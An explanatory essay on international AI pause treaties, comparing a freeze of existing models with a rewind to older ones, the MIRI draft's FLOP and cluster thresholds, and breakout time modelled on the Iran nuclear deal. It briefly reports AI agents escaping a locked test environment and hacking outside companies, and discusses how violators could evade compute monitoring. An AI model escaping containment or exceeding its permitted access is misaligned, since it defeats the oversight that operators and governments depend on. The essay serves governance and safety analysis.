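# Rewinding or pausing the AI frontier: whitelists of older models and their effect on treaty thresholds

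## What a pause permits and where the cut-off date falls

An international pause on AI development is an agreement among states to stop building AI models stronger than those that already exist. Its supporters mostly fear that a much stronger model would escape human control, and most of their proposals would ban new training above a certain size. When such a ban takes effect, companies will already have finished models, some only weeks old, so the treaty must also specify whether anyone may keep running them. It could allow all of them, or only those that predate an earlier cut-off date, which would take the newest models out of service.

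As of early December 2026, no binding agreement between states limits the training of AI models or takes any model out of use, so no treaty in force has had to settle what a pause permits or where the cut-off date falls. Talk of slowing down did become respectable that year. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had got out of a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. Its signatories were more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, by the count of Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message.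 The letter does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, and the think tank IFP finds the word "pacing" vague enough to cover many different policies. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argue that inspectors with broad access to the laboratories could already verify a slowdown between the United States and China, and that only the political will is missing.

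*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a nonprofit that regards superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than humans at every mental task, as a threat to human survival. The draft concentrates on training, but Scher and colleagues warn that if someone has already trained a model that can do catastrophic harm just by running, governments must control its use as well.

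### Training a model and running one

A modern AI model is a file of numbers called weights, hundreds of billions to trillions of them, which together determine the model's output for any input. In training, chips run the model over a vast body of text and other data, measure how far each output falls from the target, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. Developers usually do this in stages. Pre-training builds general ability, and post-training adjusts the weights further so that the model follows instructions, reasons at length or writes better code. In inference, chips run the trained model to answer requests, and the weights stay fixed.

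Developers measure the work of training in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. The totals are so large that finishing in a reasonable time takes thousands of chips. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calculates that sixteen H100s, which are common Nvidia AI chips, would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. That is the draft treaty's ceiling for new training and a little less than some near-frontier models of 2025 took. At that rate, the same chips would need two centuries to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The chips must also work as one machine, because each adjustment of the weights draws on results from all of them. Training therefore needs fast links between chips, while inference, as Scher and colleagues note of the methods of 2025, can use much slower ones.

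Running a finished model mainly takes enough memory to hold the weights. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen could hold a hypothetical model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each, which would fill 1,000 gigabytes. The leading companies do not publish the sizes of their models. Thirteen chips could run a copy for a small group, but companies fill whole data centres with inference because they serve millions of customers. Inspectors who want to stop large training runs can therefore look for large clusters of chips, but to enforce a ban on a finished model they would have to find even a pair of servers in a back room.

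### Freeze and rewind

The frontier is the capability level of the strongest existing models, released or not. A freeze bans stronger new models and lets the existing ones stay in use. A rewind also withdraws the newest existing models, so the permitted frontier lies below the one already reached.

A pause or a rewind can take the form of a whitelist, a list of the models that anyone may lawfully run, with all others forbidden. The simplest way to draw one up is to set a cut-off date by which a model must have finished training. If the cut-off is the day the pause begins, every finished model qualifies and the frontier stays where it was. If the cut-off is nine months earlier, the list excludes every model finished in those nine months.

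The MIRI draft is a freeze. It would let people keep using any model created before the agreement, even one whose training exceeded the new ceiling, and post-train it within a limit. The ceiling is far below the amount of training that went into the best existing models, so new models would probably be weaker than the old ones still in use. MIRI intends this as a precaution, because nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, includes an even plainer freeze among its options. The government could make companies use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training. Even then, engineers could keep making the existing models cheaper to run.

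*AI breakout time*, an essay posted on LessWrong in September 2026, proposes destroying the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1, so that anyone who broke the treaty would start further from a dangerous capability. The essay also distinguishes a freeze that holds each company at its own level from one that lets laggards catch up with the leader but go no further. A whitelist of existing models is close to the first kind, since a company whose best model is a year behind could rent a better one but could not train its own to catch up.

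### Three cut-offs applied to the models of 2026

Suppose a pause begins in December 2026. The strongest models on the market by then include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which was released on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The research group Epoch AI keeps an index that combines many benchmark results into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on it, GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, and Fable 5.2 scores 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 for the last figure. Together, release dates and index scores give a rough picture of what each cut-off leaves available.

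| Cut-off | Strongest models left in use | Examples of withdrawn models | Top score left |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 (freeze) | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 | None | 174 |
| End of June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (9 June), GPT-5.5 Pro (23 April) | Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 | 162.5 |
| End of December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (11 December), Gemini 3 Pro (18 November) | The above, plus Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro | 155.1 |

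"June 2026" is too loose for a treaty. A cut-off on 1 June instead of 30 June would remove Claude Fable 5. That would barely lower the overall frontier, because GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 161.7 on the index, would stay. But Anthropic's best remaining model on the index would be Claude Opus 4.8, at 157.7, four points behind OpenAI's. Negotiators could expect companies to fight over a difference of a few weeks. The choice of date matters less between countries. The best Chinese model on the index trailed the best American one by 8.6 points at the end of December 2025 and by 8.9 at the end of June 2026, so rewinding to either date would not close the gap or widen it much.

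Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a nine-month rewind gives up 10.5 points (14 × 9/12), about the distance between DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of January 2025, and GPT-5. But releases come in jumps, so the actual loss depends on where the rewind starts. Nine months before Claude Fable 5 came out, the leader was GPT-5, which scored 12.5 points lower. Nine months before December 2026, the leader was GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, which scored more than 15 points below Fable 5.2. The trend line probably understates the loss from a rewind that begins just after a strong release.

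The index scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, roughly three points either way. A nine-month rewind lowers scores by much more than that margin, but a three-month rewind lowers them by about 3.5 points on the trend, which barely exceeds it. The index also measures performance on benchmarks, so a model that scores ten points lower could still have most of a particular dangerous skill, or none of it.

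### Release dates and finishing dates

The table relies on release dates because companies publish them. A cut-off needs the date on which training finished, which can be months earlier. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, dates the rollout of Claude Mythos Preview to early April 2026 and describes its distribution since then as strictly limited. The public got a model of that class only on 9 June, with Claude Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) puts the interval at less than three months. Mythos Preview would pass a 1 June cut-off based on when training finished, though most people had never been able to use it. Fable 5, an update of it, might or might not pass, because its release date doesn't show when its training finished.

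A whitelist would have to identify particular files, because names are no more reliable than release dates. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, with extra safeguards in Fable against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so a whitelist of weights would admit both or neither. The name "Claude Fable" also covers three successive releases, which are the June version, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Fable 5.1 came out at the start of September and was better at coding than the June version, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

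AI Futures Project suggests that companies should do AI research and development only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule is much narrower than a rewind, because customers could still use the newest models for everything else.

### Unreleased, half-trained and altered models

At any given time, laboratories hold models that they have not released. The OpenAI models that broke out of their test environment in July 2026 were unreleased, as IFP recounts. If the whitelist admits every model that has finished training, companies could keep releasing models they already hold after the pause begins, and the public would see capabilities rise during a supposed freeze. If it admits only released models, laboratories have a reason to release unfinished or badly tested ones before the deadline. If negotiators announce a cut-off date that has already passed, companies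 cannot rush to meet it, although they could still lie about when a model was finished.

Half-trained models raise a similar problem. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, and each checkpoint is a working model, though weaker than the planned one. A company could declare its latest checkpoint finished just before the pause and then try to continue training it. Under the definitions that Scher and colleagues propose, any training of an AI created before the agreement counts as post-training, which they cap at 10²³ FLOP. Their wording leaves open whether a checkpoint is such an AI. If it is, a company that stopped a 10²⁶ FLOP run halfway could keep the weaker model but train it only slightly further, because the remaining 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be five hundred times the cap.

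Post-training of a permitted model is harder to dismiss, because it can improve the model substantially. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and, less than four weeks later, R1, which it made by post-training the V3 base model. On Epoch AI's index V3 scores 133.1 and R1 139.7, a gain of 6.6 points, which is between five and six months of progress at the frontier's usual rate. A whitelist with a generous allowance for post-training could thus undo much of a short rewind. The MIRI allowance looks tight enough to prevent a repeat. Scher and colleagues put V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and MIRI puts R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ in total, so even allowing for rounding the difference is probably well above 10²³. A model can also improve without any change to its weights. Scher and colleagues expect that new ways of wording prompts may make an old model perform much better, and they would have inspectors watch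 for this.

### Whitelists of models and whitelists of methods

This literature also uses "whitelist" for lists of things other than models. The AI Technique Whitelist in the draft by Scher and colleagues lists approved training methods, and any training run large enough to need monitoring may use only those. As MIRI describes the idea, developers could use algorithms that existed before the agreement, and inspectors would flag any invented later as evidence of forbidden research. Choussat and Khoja use the word for the subjects in which post-training might continue during a slowdown, such as medicine or resistance to misuse.

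A treaty can have a list of methods without a list of models, as the MIRI draft does. A treaty that rewinds the frontier probably needs both, and their cut-off dates can differ. Developers keep what they learned from building a model even after its weights are deleted. If the list of methods runs up to the day of the treaty but the list of models stops a year earlier, a small, legal training run could use techniques developed for models that nobody may run any more.

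## The case for freezing at the current frontier

Large training runs are much easier to find than copies of a finished model. If governments freeze development by stopping those runs before anyone builds a dangerous model, they never have to supervise what millions of people do with existing models. Scher and colleagues announced their draft treaty as a way to halt progress toward superintelligence "while preserving access to current, beneficial AI applications".

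### What the MIRI draft prohibits

The draft sorts training runs by how much computation they use. It sets a lower limit for post-training, which starts from whatever the model can already do.

| | Up to 10²² FLOP | 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Above 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Free | Approval and monitoring | Approval and monitoring | Prohibited |
| Post-training a model, old or new | Free | Approval and monitoring | Prohibited | Prohibited |

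Below 10²² FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, developers need no permission. Above it, they must give their training code, their data and an estimate of the total computation to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would administer the treaty. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must both approve the run in writing. The agency can ask for checkpoints during the run and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also make exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for work such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations.

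An earlier text, *Article IV* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same FLOP limits but lets a developer go ahead if the agency neither replies nor asks for more time within 30 days. Scher and colleagues dropped that rule and added American and Chinese inspectors, because they expect each country to insist on checking the other itself.

FLOP limits don't work if developers can train in secret, so the draft also covers hardware. Governments would have 120 days to locate every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a registered, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares that much hardware to a well-funded university laboratory's cluster. A cluster of this size can perform 10²² FLOP in about a week, so its owner could do small runs freely but would need two years to train a prohibited new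 model.

An evader could still have linked thousands of small clusters over the internet. MIRI therefore added a second limit, under which any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory (the amount in sixteen H100s) must also register. According to *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces the evader to run five times as many sites.

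The registration threshold and the compute limit fit together worst for post-training. At the rate that Scher and colleagues assume, sixteen H100s would reach the 10²³ FLOP limit in 73 days, and nobody has to register a cluster of that size. Someone who had downloaded a strong open model could therefore post-train it past the limit on such a cluster. That would be illegal, but inspectors would have no routine way of noticing it.

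### Why old models may exceed the limit for new ones

The draft forbids a new model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP but permits an old one trained with fifty times as much, which seems backwards at first. The models already above the 10²⁴ ceiling would stay legal. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 of them by mid-2025, and MIRI puts about 30 above 10²⁵.

The permission for old models rests mostly on experience with them, while the ceiling on training computation is a guess about models that nobody has seen. MIRI would prefer to limit abilities directly, but nobody can tell what a model will be able to do until it exists, and by then it may be too late to contain it. Computation is a crude stand-in for ability, but a developer can estimate it, and an inspector can check it, before training begins. Existing models don't need a stand-in because people have already tested and used them.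 When MIRI explained its thresholds, it judged that the frontier models of the day were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense.

That experience is incomplete. MIRI concedes that tests often miss some of what a model can do. It also notes that AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons.

The abilities of new models are much harder to predict. Formulas called "scaling laws" use the amount of training computation to predict how well a model will predict text, but that score does not translate directly into the ability to do AI research or plan an attack. The formulas also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, and both have been improving quickly. MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog with a cliff somewhere ahead, where the driver ought to brake. It calls its own ceiling a gamble that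 10²⁴ FLOP, with the algorithms available before the treaty, is too little to produce superintelligence.

MIRI's other reason is that it imagined the treaty coming into force one to two years after it wrote, by which time better algorithms would let developers get the same ability from less computation. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed falls about threefold a year, and suspects that the true rate is faster. After two years at the threefold rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match one that needed 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP when MIRI wrote, more than twice what DeepSeek-R1 took. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

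This matters for a treaty signed now, in December 2026, because Scher and colleagues compared their ceiling with the models of August 2025, sixteen months ago. At the slowest rate in Barnett's range, a training run at the ceiling can now match what would have taken about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in August 2025, roughly level with R1. At the fastest rate, it can match a run of more than 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To keep new models as far below the 2025 frontier as the draft intended, negotiators would have to cut the ceiling to about 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP even at the slowest rate. The old models need no such adjustment because their weights are fixed.

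The draft tries to stop this drift after the treaty is signed by restricting research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress at once. A freeze on training runs would therefore lose force, perhaps suddenly, if research continued.

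There is also a practical reason to keep allowing old models. Developers have published the weights of many of them, and Scher and colleagues think governments cannot feasibly stop people from using those models, though they can stop large modifications. This is a good argument for allowing open models, but a much weaker one for allowing a closed model whose weights are stored only on one company's servers.

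Scher and colleagues cite arms control treaties as precedents for setting a limit below what already exists. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of capital ships, and the START treaty of 1991 made the United States and the Soviet Union phase out more than four thousand warheads each. Both treaties removed weapons that states already had, as a rewind would remove existing models. Scher and colleagues also cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which is closer to a freeze. It capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons to hinder the development of bigger warheads, and left existing warheads in place.

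### A thousandfold disagreement about the ceiling

Other proposals show how little anyone knows about where to put the ceiling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, only four of which give numbers. Besides the MIRI draft, these are a 2025 "pause button" plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. Two of them also limit processing speed in FLOP per second, which the table converts into H100s.

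| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Training licensed or monitored above | Speed prohibited above | Speed licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | No figure | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | About 10,000 H100s | About 100 H100s |
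| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | About 100,000 H100s | About 1,000 H100s |

The highest ceilings are a thousand times the lowest. Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a company whose last model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train could get a licence for one ten times larger, so the ceiling alone would not freeze anything. The speed limits would provide some of the restraint instead. At the maximum speed that Miotti and colleagues allow, a run would take just over three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, while at Aguirre's limit it would take about four months.

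Only the MIRI proposal by Scher and colleagues sets a numerical threshold for post-training. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for a modification of any size that makes a model more capable. This fits the purpose of a freeze better, but inspectors would have to judge whether the model had become more capable, whereas the MIRI rule only requires them to count operations.

A low ceiling is harder to enforce. MIRI says a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to detect than one of 10²⁴ on 1,000, and concedes that clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably. It chose the low numbers anyway because it worries more about setting the ceiling too high than about making it hard to enforce.

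MIRI wants the ceiling to prevent superintelligence. It hopes that the truly unacceptable level of capability lies above the current frontier, so its low ceiling is only a precaution. MIRI contrasts this aim with that of someone worried about job losses, who might want no new model ever to surpass today's best, since even a small improvement could put people out of work.

### Inference under a freeze

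Under the draft, the agency would monitor how registered data centres use their chips. It could station inspectors and cameras there, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the results match. If it still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. But inspectors mainly need to establish whether the chips are training a new model, and don't need to know what customers ask a chatbot. Sites with less than 16 H100-equivalents would have no inspectors.

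Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to confirm that no training is happening than to confirm that an existing model is doing nothing dangerous. They thought it was enough to confirm the absence of training because, as of August 2025, it did not seem obvious that running existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much.

Barnett makes the same argument a year later and states its premises more precisely. He calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it can directly cause a catastrophe, can substantially help to develop another model that could, or could be modified to do either. In his judgement, existing models meet none of these conditions, so a treaty can let people keep running them.

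The conditions about modification are demanding because, to pass, a model must be harmless as it stands and stay harmless after any post-training that the treaty permits or that goes undetected. With the MIRI numbers, that includes at least 73 days of post-training on sixteen unregistered H100s.

Barnett accepts that the argument fails once a catastrophically dangerous model exists. Governments would then have to monitor inference too, either by detecting forbidden uses such as weapons work and AI research, or by verifying that chips run only approved models. They would also have to control very small clusters, because even the largest open models would fit on a cluster too small to require registration under the MIRI draft. Deleting the model would not be enough, because no state can yet prove to another that every copy is gone. Barnett thinks containing such a model might be prohibitively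 difficult, and considers its development almost impossible to reverse.

A freeze therefore has a deadline, and nobody knows when it is. Barnett expects no clear warning, so governments may recognise the point of no return only after passing it. He wants them to start now with measures well short of a halt: tracking AI chips, keeping chip manufacturing concentrated, funding research on monitoring, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and opening talks between the United States and China. These measures only keep the option of a freeze open, so one can support them without supporting a freeze.

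The same uncertainty applies to models already built, which makes a freeze harder to defend. If nobody can say where the dangerous level begins, it is hard to be confident that the newest model is still below it. MIRI can reply that people have at least used the existing models. That is a good reply for a model with a year of public use, but a weak one for a model that was released last month or that a laboratory has never released. Barnett states that existing models are not catastrophically dangerous but presents no evidence. *AI breakout time* disputes this claim for GPT-6, predicting that the model will drastically accelerate the automation of AI research, and criticizes advocates of a pause for mostly assuming that only future models need controlling.

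### Continued use as a reason to sign

A freeze also requires people to give up less. Barnett expects the economy, the armed forces and daily life to grow more dependent on AI, which will make the downsides of restraint more visible and popular opposition more likely. If existing models stay in service, a hospital that uses one to draft its letters loses nothing on the day the treaty starts and gives up only future improvements. Barnett says briefly that a good system of restraint would ideally work this way.

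Scher and colleagues would use continued access to AI as an incentive to join. Under their draft, members could keep buying AI chips and running permitted models under supervision, while there would be a presumption against selling chips to non-members. If that incentive proved too weak, members could also stop non-members from renting chips in their data centres or using their models over the internet. A country with no frontier laboratory would give up very little by joining, since it was not about to train a frontier model anyway. It would gain a lot, and would gain more if the permitted models were better.

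Scher and colleagues faced a similar choice about hardware. If states destroyed the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would greatly lengthen the breakout time. They decided that the extra time was not clearly worth losing everything the chips do, given that inspectors could track the chips. Their leniency towards old models follows the same reasoning, and they admit they may not have struck the best balance.

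The political advantage has limits. Companies and investors have paid for data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving, and a freeze would hurt them badly even if they kept every customer. Scher and colleagues list costs to industry and financial markets among the drawbacks of their plan, along with the loss of the American lead. A freeze would preserve more of that lead than they suggest, because American companies would keep the best models in service. China would have to accept staying behind, but that would be largely true under a rewind too.

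Continued use also makes mistakes harder to correct. If governments freeze the frontier and discover two years later that a permitted model is dangerous, they will have to withdraw it from people who have built their work around it.

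## The case for rewinding to older models

Someone who has a harmless model may need little more work to build a dangerous one. Supporters of a rewind therefore have to show that a violator who started from the newest models could build something dangerous before other states noticed and stopped it, even if those models are not dangerous themselves.

*AI breakout time*, the LessWrong essay that proposes destroying GPT-6, makes this argument in detail. Its author wrote it quickly, to publish it before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping planned for late September 2026, and admits that it is vague in places. Breakout time is how long a violator would need to get from what it has to a dangerous capability. The author wants negotiators to choose a minimum breakout time first, then permit only models from which a skilled, well-funded team would need at least that long to reach the dangerous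 capability.

### Why the last stretch may go fastest

Researchers already use AI models to help build the next ones, including by fine-tuning systems, improving the training process and trying out new ideas. Each new frontier model, including those that companies use only internally, takes over a little more of this work, so progress speeds up as capability rises. The author expects going from 80 to 100 per cent of the way to a dangerous capability to take less time than going from 60 to 80. A model at 80 per cent might do no harm itself, but a treaty violator who started from it could reach the dangerous capability before inspectors caught them.

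There is some evidence that using AI in research speeds up AI progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI use in research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that Anthropic built guardrails into Fable to stop it from helping with frontier model development, which suggests that the company thought such help would be useful.

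An AI that could do much of the work of AI development might also find more efficient algorithms, which Scher and colleagues warn could make up for a treaty's limits on chips. A better permitted model would then be most useful to someone with a small hidden cluster, the kind of violator the treaty is meant to slow down.

The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose a violator advances in steps of ten percentage points, and each step takes 12 months without AI help. Using its best model at each stage, it works 1.5 times as fast between 60 and 70 per cent, then 2, 3 and 4 times as fast on the next three steps. The four steps then take 8, 6, 4 and 3 months.

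| Permitted model (share of the way to a dangerous capability) | Breakout time without AI help | Breakout time with AI help |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48 months | 21 months |
| 70% | 36 months | 13 months |
| 80% | 24 months | 7 months |
| 90% | 12 months | 3 months |

A model at 80 per cent is half as far from danger as a model at 60 per cent, and without AI help the breakout time from it is also half as long. With AI help the breakout time is a third as long, seven months instead of 21, so negotiators who looked only at the capability gap would overestimate it at ten and a half months.

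The table gives less support for a small rewind. Going back from 90 to 80 per cent gains four months, while going back from 70 to 60 gains eight. If progress does accelerate towards the end, withdrawing only the newest models undoes the progress that a violator would repeat fastest.

The speed-ups might also be much smaller than these, because a violator with few chips would spend much of its time waiting for experiments to finish. A better assistant could help it choose better experiments but could not make the chips run faster.

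### A target of two to three years

For this purpose, *AI breakout time* counts two capabilities as dangerous. One is full recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI can build better AI with no human help. The other is the ability to carry out attacks with biological weapons, for example by helping someone create and release a new virus. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) covers a broader list of worries, which also includes war between great powers and authoritarian governments that nobody can ever remove.

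The essay sets a target of at least two to three years. The underlying goal is one year, which the essay concedes is somewhat arbitrary. That is roughly how long slow institutions need to react, since many hold their top-level meetings only annually. The rest is a margin for error, because nobody can predict AI progress precisely. The essay argues that it would be much better to aim for three years and get one than to aim for one year and get four months.

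It is less clear that the proposed withdrawals would reach the target. The author believes that at the current pace AI is only one to two years from full recursive self-improvement, about a year short of what the treaty would need. Destroying those three models would leave the first Claude Fable 5, from June, so a rewind in September 2026 would undo about three months of releases. The missing time would have to come from slowing the violator down, which is plausible because someone working in secret with few chips would be much slower than OpenAI. But the author doesn't calculate how much slower, and presents the list of models to destroy as a gut instinct. The author also allows that a pause with GPT-6 still in use might work, with less room for mistakes.

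Anyone who wanted to destroy the predecessors of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra would presumably want to destroy these newer models too. Going back from Fable 5.2 to the June version of Fable would now undo about ten months of progress at the usual rate on Epoch AI's index.

### The Iran nuclear deal as a model

The essay takes its design from the 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share to a few per cent for power stations and to about 90 per cent for bombs. Iran's breakout time was the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, excluding the time to build the bomb itself.

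American negotiators had instructions to lengthen Iran's breakout time to one year and keep it there for at least a decade, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). Before the talks, it was two to three months, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021). The negotiators lengthened it by limiting several things at once.

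| | Before the deal | Under the deal | Duration of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium in stock | 12,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Highest enrichment | Nearly 20% | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Centrifuges | 19,000 of various types | 5,060 enriching, all first-generation | 10 years |
| Breakout time | 2–3 months | About 12 months | More than 10 years |

Limiting Iran's centrifuges alone would not have been enough. Before the talks, Iran had enough low-enriched uranium to make half a dozen bombs after further enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program*. The deal allowed only 300 kilograms, about a quarter of what one bomb needs, according to *Section 3* of the association's guide to the deal. To make a bomb, Iran would also have had to enrich a lot of fresh uranium.

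The number of centrifuges then determined how long breakout took. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculates that with the stock held at 300 kilograms, Iran would have needed 13 times the enrichment capacity to break out in four weeks instead of 12 months. Four weeks is one-thirteenth of a year, so doubling the centrifuges would likewise have halved the time.

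In a treaty on AI, chips would correspond to centrifuges and existing models to the stock of enriched uranium. A freeze limits the chips but leaves all the existing models in place. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran went further and cut the country's stock of enriched uranium by 97.5 per cent. This is the most persuasive part of the comparison for anyone who already thinks in terms of breakout.

### Where the comparison fails

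*AI breakout time* points out that an AI model gives a violator a head start and also speeds up the rest of the work, whereas enriched uranium gives only a head start. This makes the starting point matter more for AI than it did for Iran, and it makes breakout time much harder to calculate. An engineer can work out the time to a bomb from the uranium stock and the centrifuges with simple arithmetic, but an estimate for AI depends on how much each successive model would help a violator who has not built it yet.

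Nobody knows the level at which AI becomes dangerous, either. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for a bomb, but there is no such number for AI, so "80 per cent of the way" is meaningful only as an illustration and couldn't be used in a treaty. Negotiators would have to guess both the dangerous level and how long a violator would take to reach it.

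Uranium, unlike model weights, also cannot be copied. Once Iran had diluted or converted its uranium enriched to 20 per cent under an interim agreement, it no longer had that material to use, but if a company deletes a file of weights, an identical file may survive elsewhere.

Iran had never built a bomb, and its centrifuges were in a few known plants, whereas AI chips already exist in enormous numbers and nobody monitors them well. The essay argues that new chips would be easier to control than new centrifuges were. Most centrifuge parts have at least one Western, one Chinese and one Russian supplier, but only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. It produces about 60 a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, and relies on a single company, Carl Zeiss, for the optics. Governments could stop the chip supply from growing by controlling one or two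 firms, although this wouldn't affect the chips already in use.

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran's breakout time was back to three or four months by December 2020. By November 2024 it was a week or less, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Iran was by then enriching uranium to 60 per cent, and its stock of that material grew from 182 to 275 kilograms between October 2024 and February 2025. *AI breakout time* attributes the deal's collapse to politics, not to the breakout design, and considers China an easier partner than Iran. China may be easier to trust, but it has its own AI laboratories and far greater resources than Iran, so it could also break out much faster.

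How a treaty withdraws models affects how quickly a state that leaves it could use them again. The state could have its own models running within hours if governments had only locked the newest weights away, but it would have to train them again if every copy had been destroyed.

### Older models in exchange for more chips

Negotiators could lengthen the breakout time by permitting only weaker models or by permitting fewer chips. The essay suggests that a limit of N chips per organisation with GPT-6 as the best permitted model might give about the same breakout time as a limit of 2N with the first Fable 5. The author offers this as an example and gives no evidence for the factor of two.

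The invented numbers from the earlier table happen to give a similar result. If the violator's speed is proportional to its chips and the times in the table are for N chips, a model at 80 per cent with N chips gives seven months, and a model at 70 per cent with 2N chips gives six and a half. Both are far short of two years. To reach two years, the treaty would have to cut the chip limit to 29 per cent of N with the newer model or 54 per cent of N with the older one.

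Rewinding would let people who use AI run the older model on nearly twice as many chips. A country that wants cheap, plentiful AI for millions of routine tasks might therefore prefer to rewind, though one that wants help with the hardest problems in medicine might prefer the better model, even with fewer chips.

The case for rewinding is also weaker if halving the chip limit has the same effect as withdrawing GPT-6, because governments that find withdrawal too painful can tighten the chip limit instead. Supporters of a rewind would have to show that deep cuts in chips are harder to agree on or enforce than withdrawal. They may be, because chips are expensive property spread over thousands of sites, while a few companies hold the weights of the leading closed models.

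### Lowering the limit later

If a treaty is meant to maintain a certain breakout time, the permitted capability level has to change whenever the actual breakout time does. *AI breakout time* proposes banning research into more efficient algorithms but expects some of it to continue illegally and leak. In the essay's toy example, the best permitted model, Model 8, is 20 per cent more powerful than Model 7. Someone then publishes a method that makes algorithms 20 per cent more efficient. The treaty authority should then seriously consider ordering the destruction of Model 8, which would leave Model 7 as the best model in use.

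The rule would also cover leaked weights. If someone published a model above the limit, the authority could hardly recall the model, so it would reduce the number of chips any organisation may hold.

A treaty can lower its chip limit only so far. Scher and colleagues estimate that if algorithms keep improving at the recent rate, the smallest cluster that inspectors need to watch will shrink by two-thirds each year. A threshold of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five after one year and fewer than two after two. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be dangerous, and inspecting data centres would no longer be enough. An authority that could also withdraw models would at least have a second way to respond.

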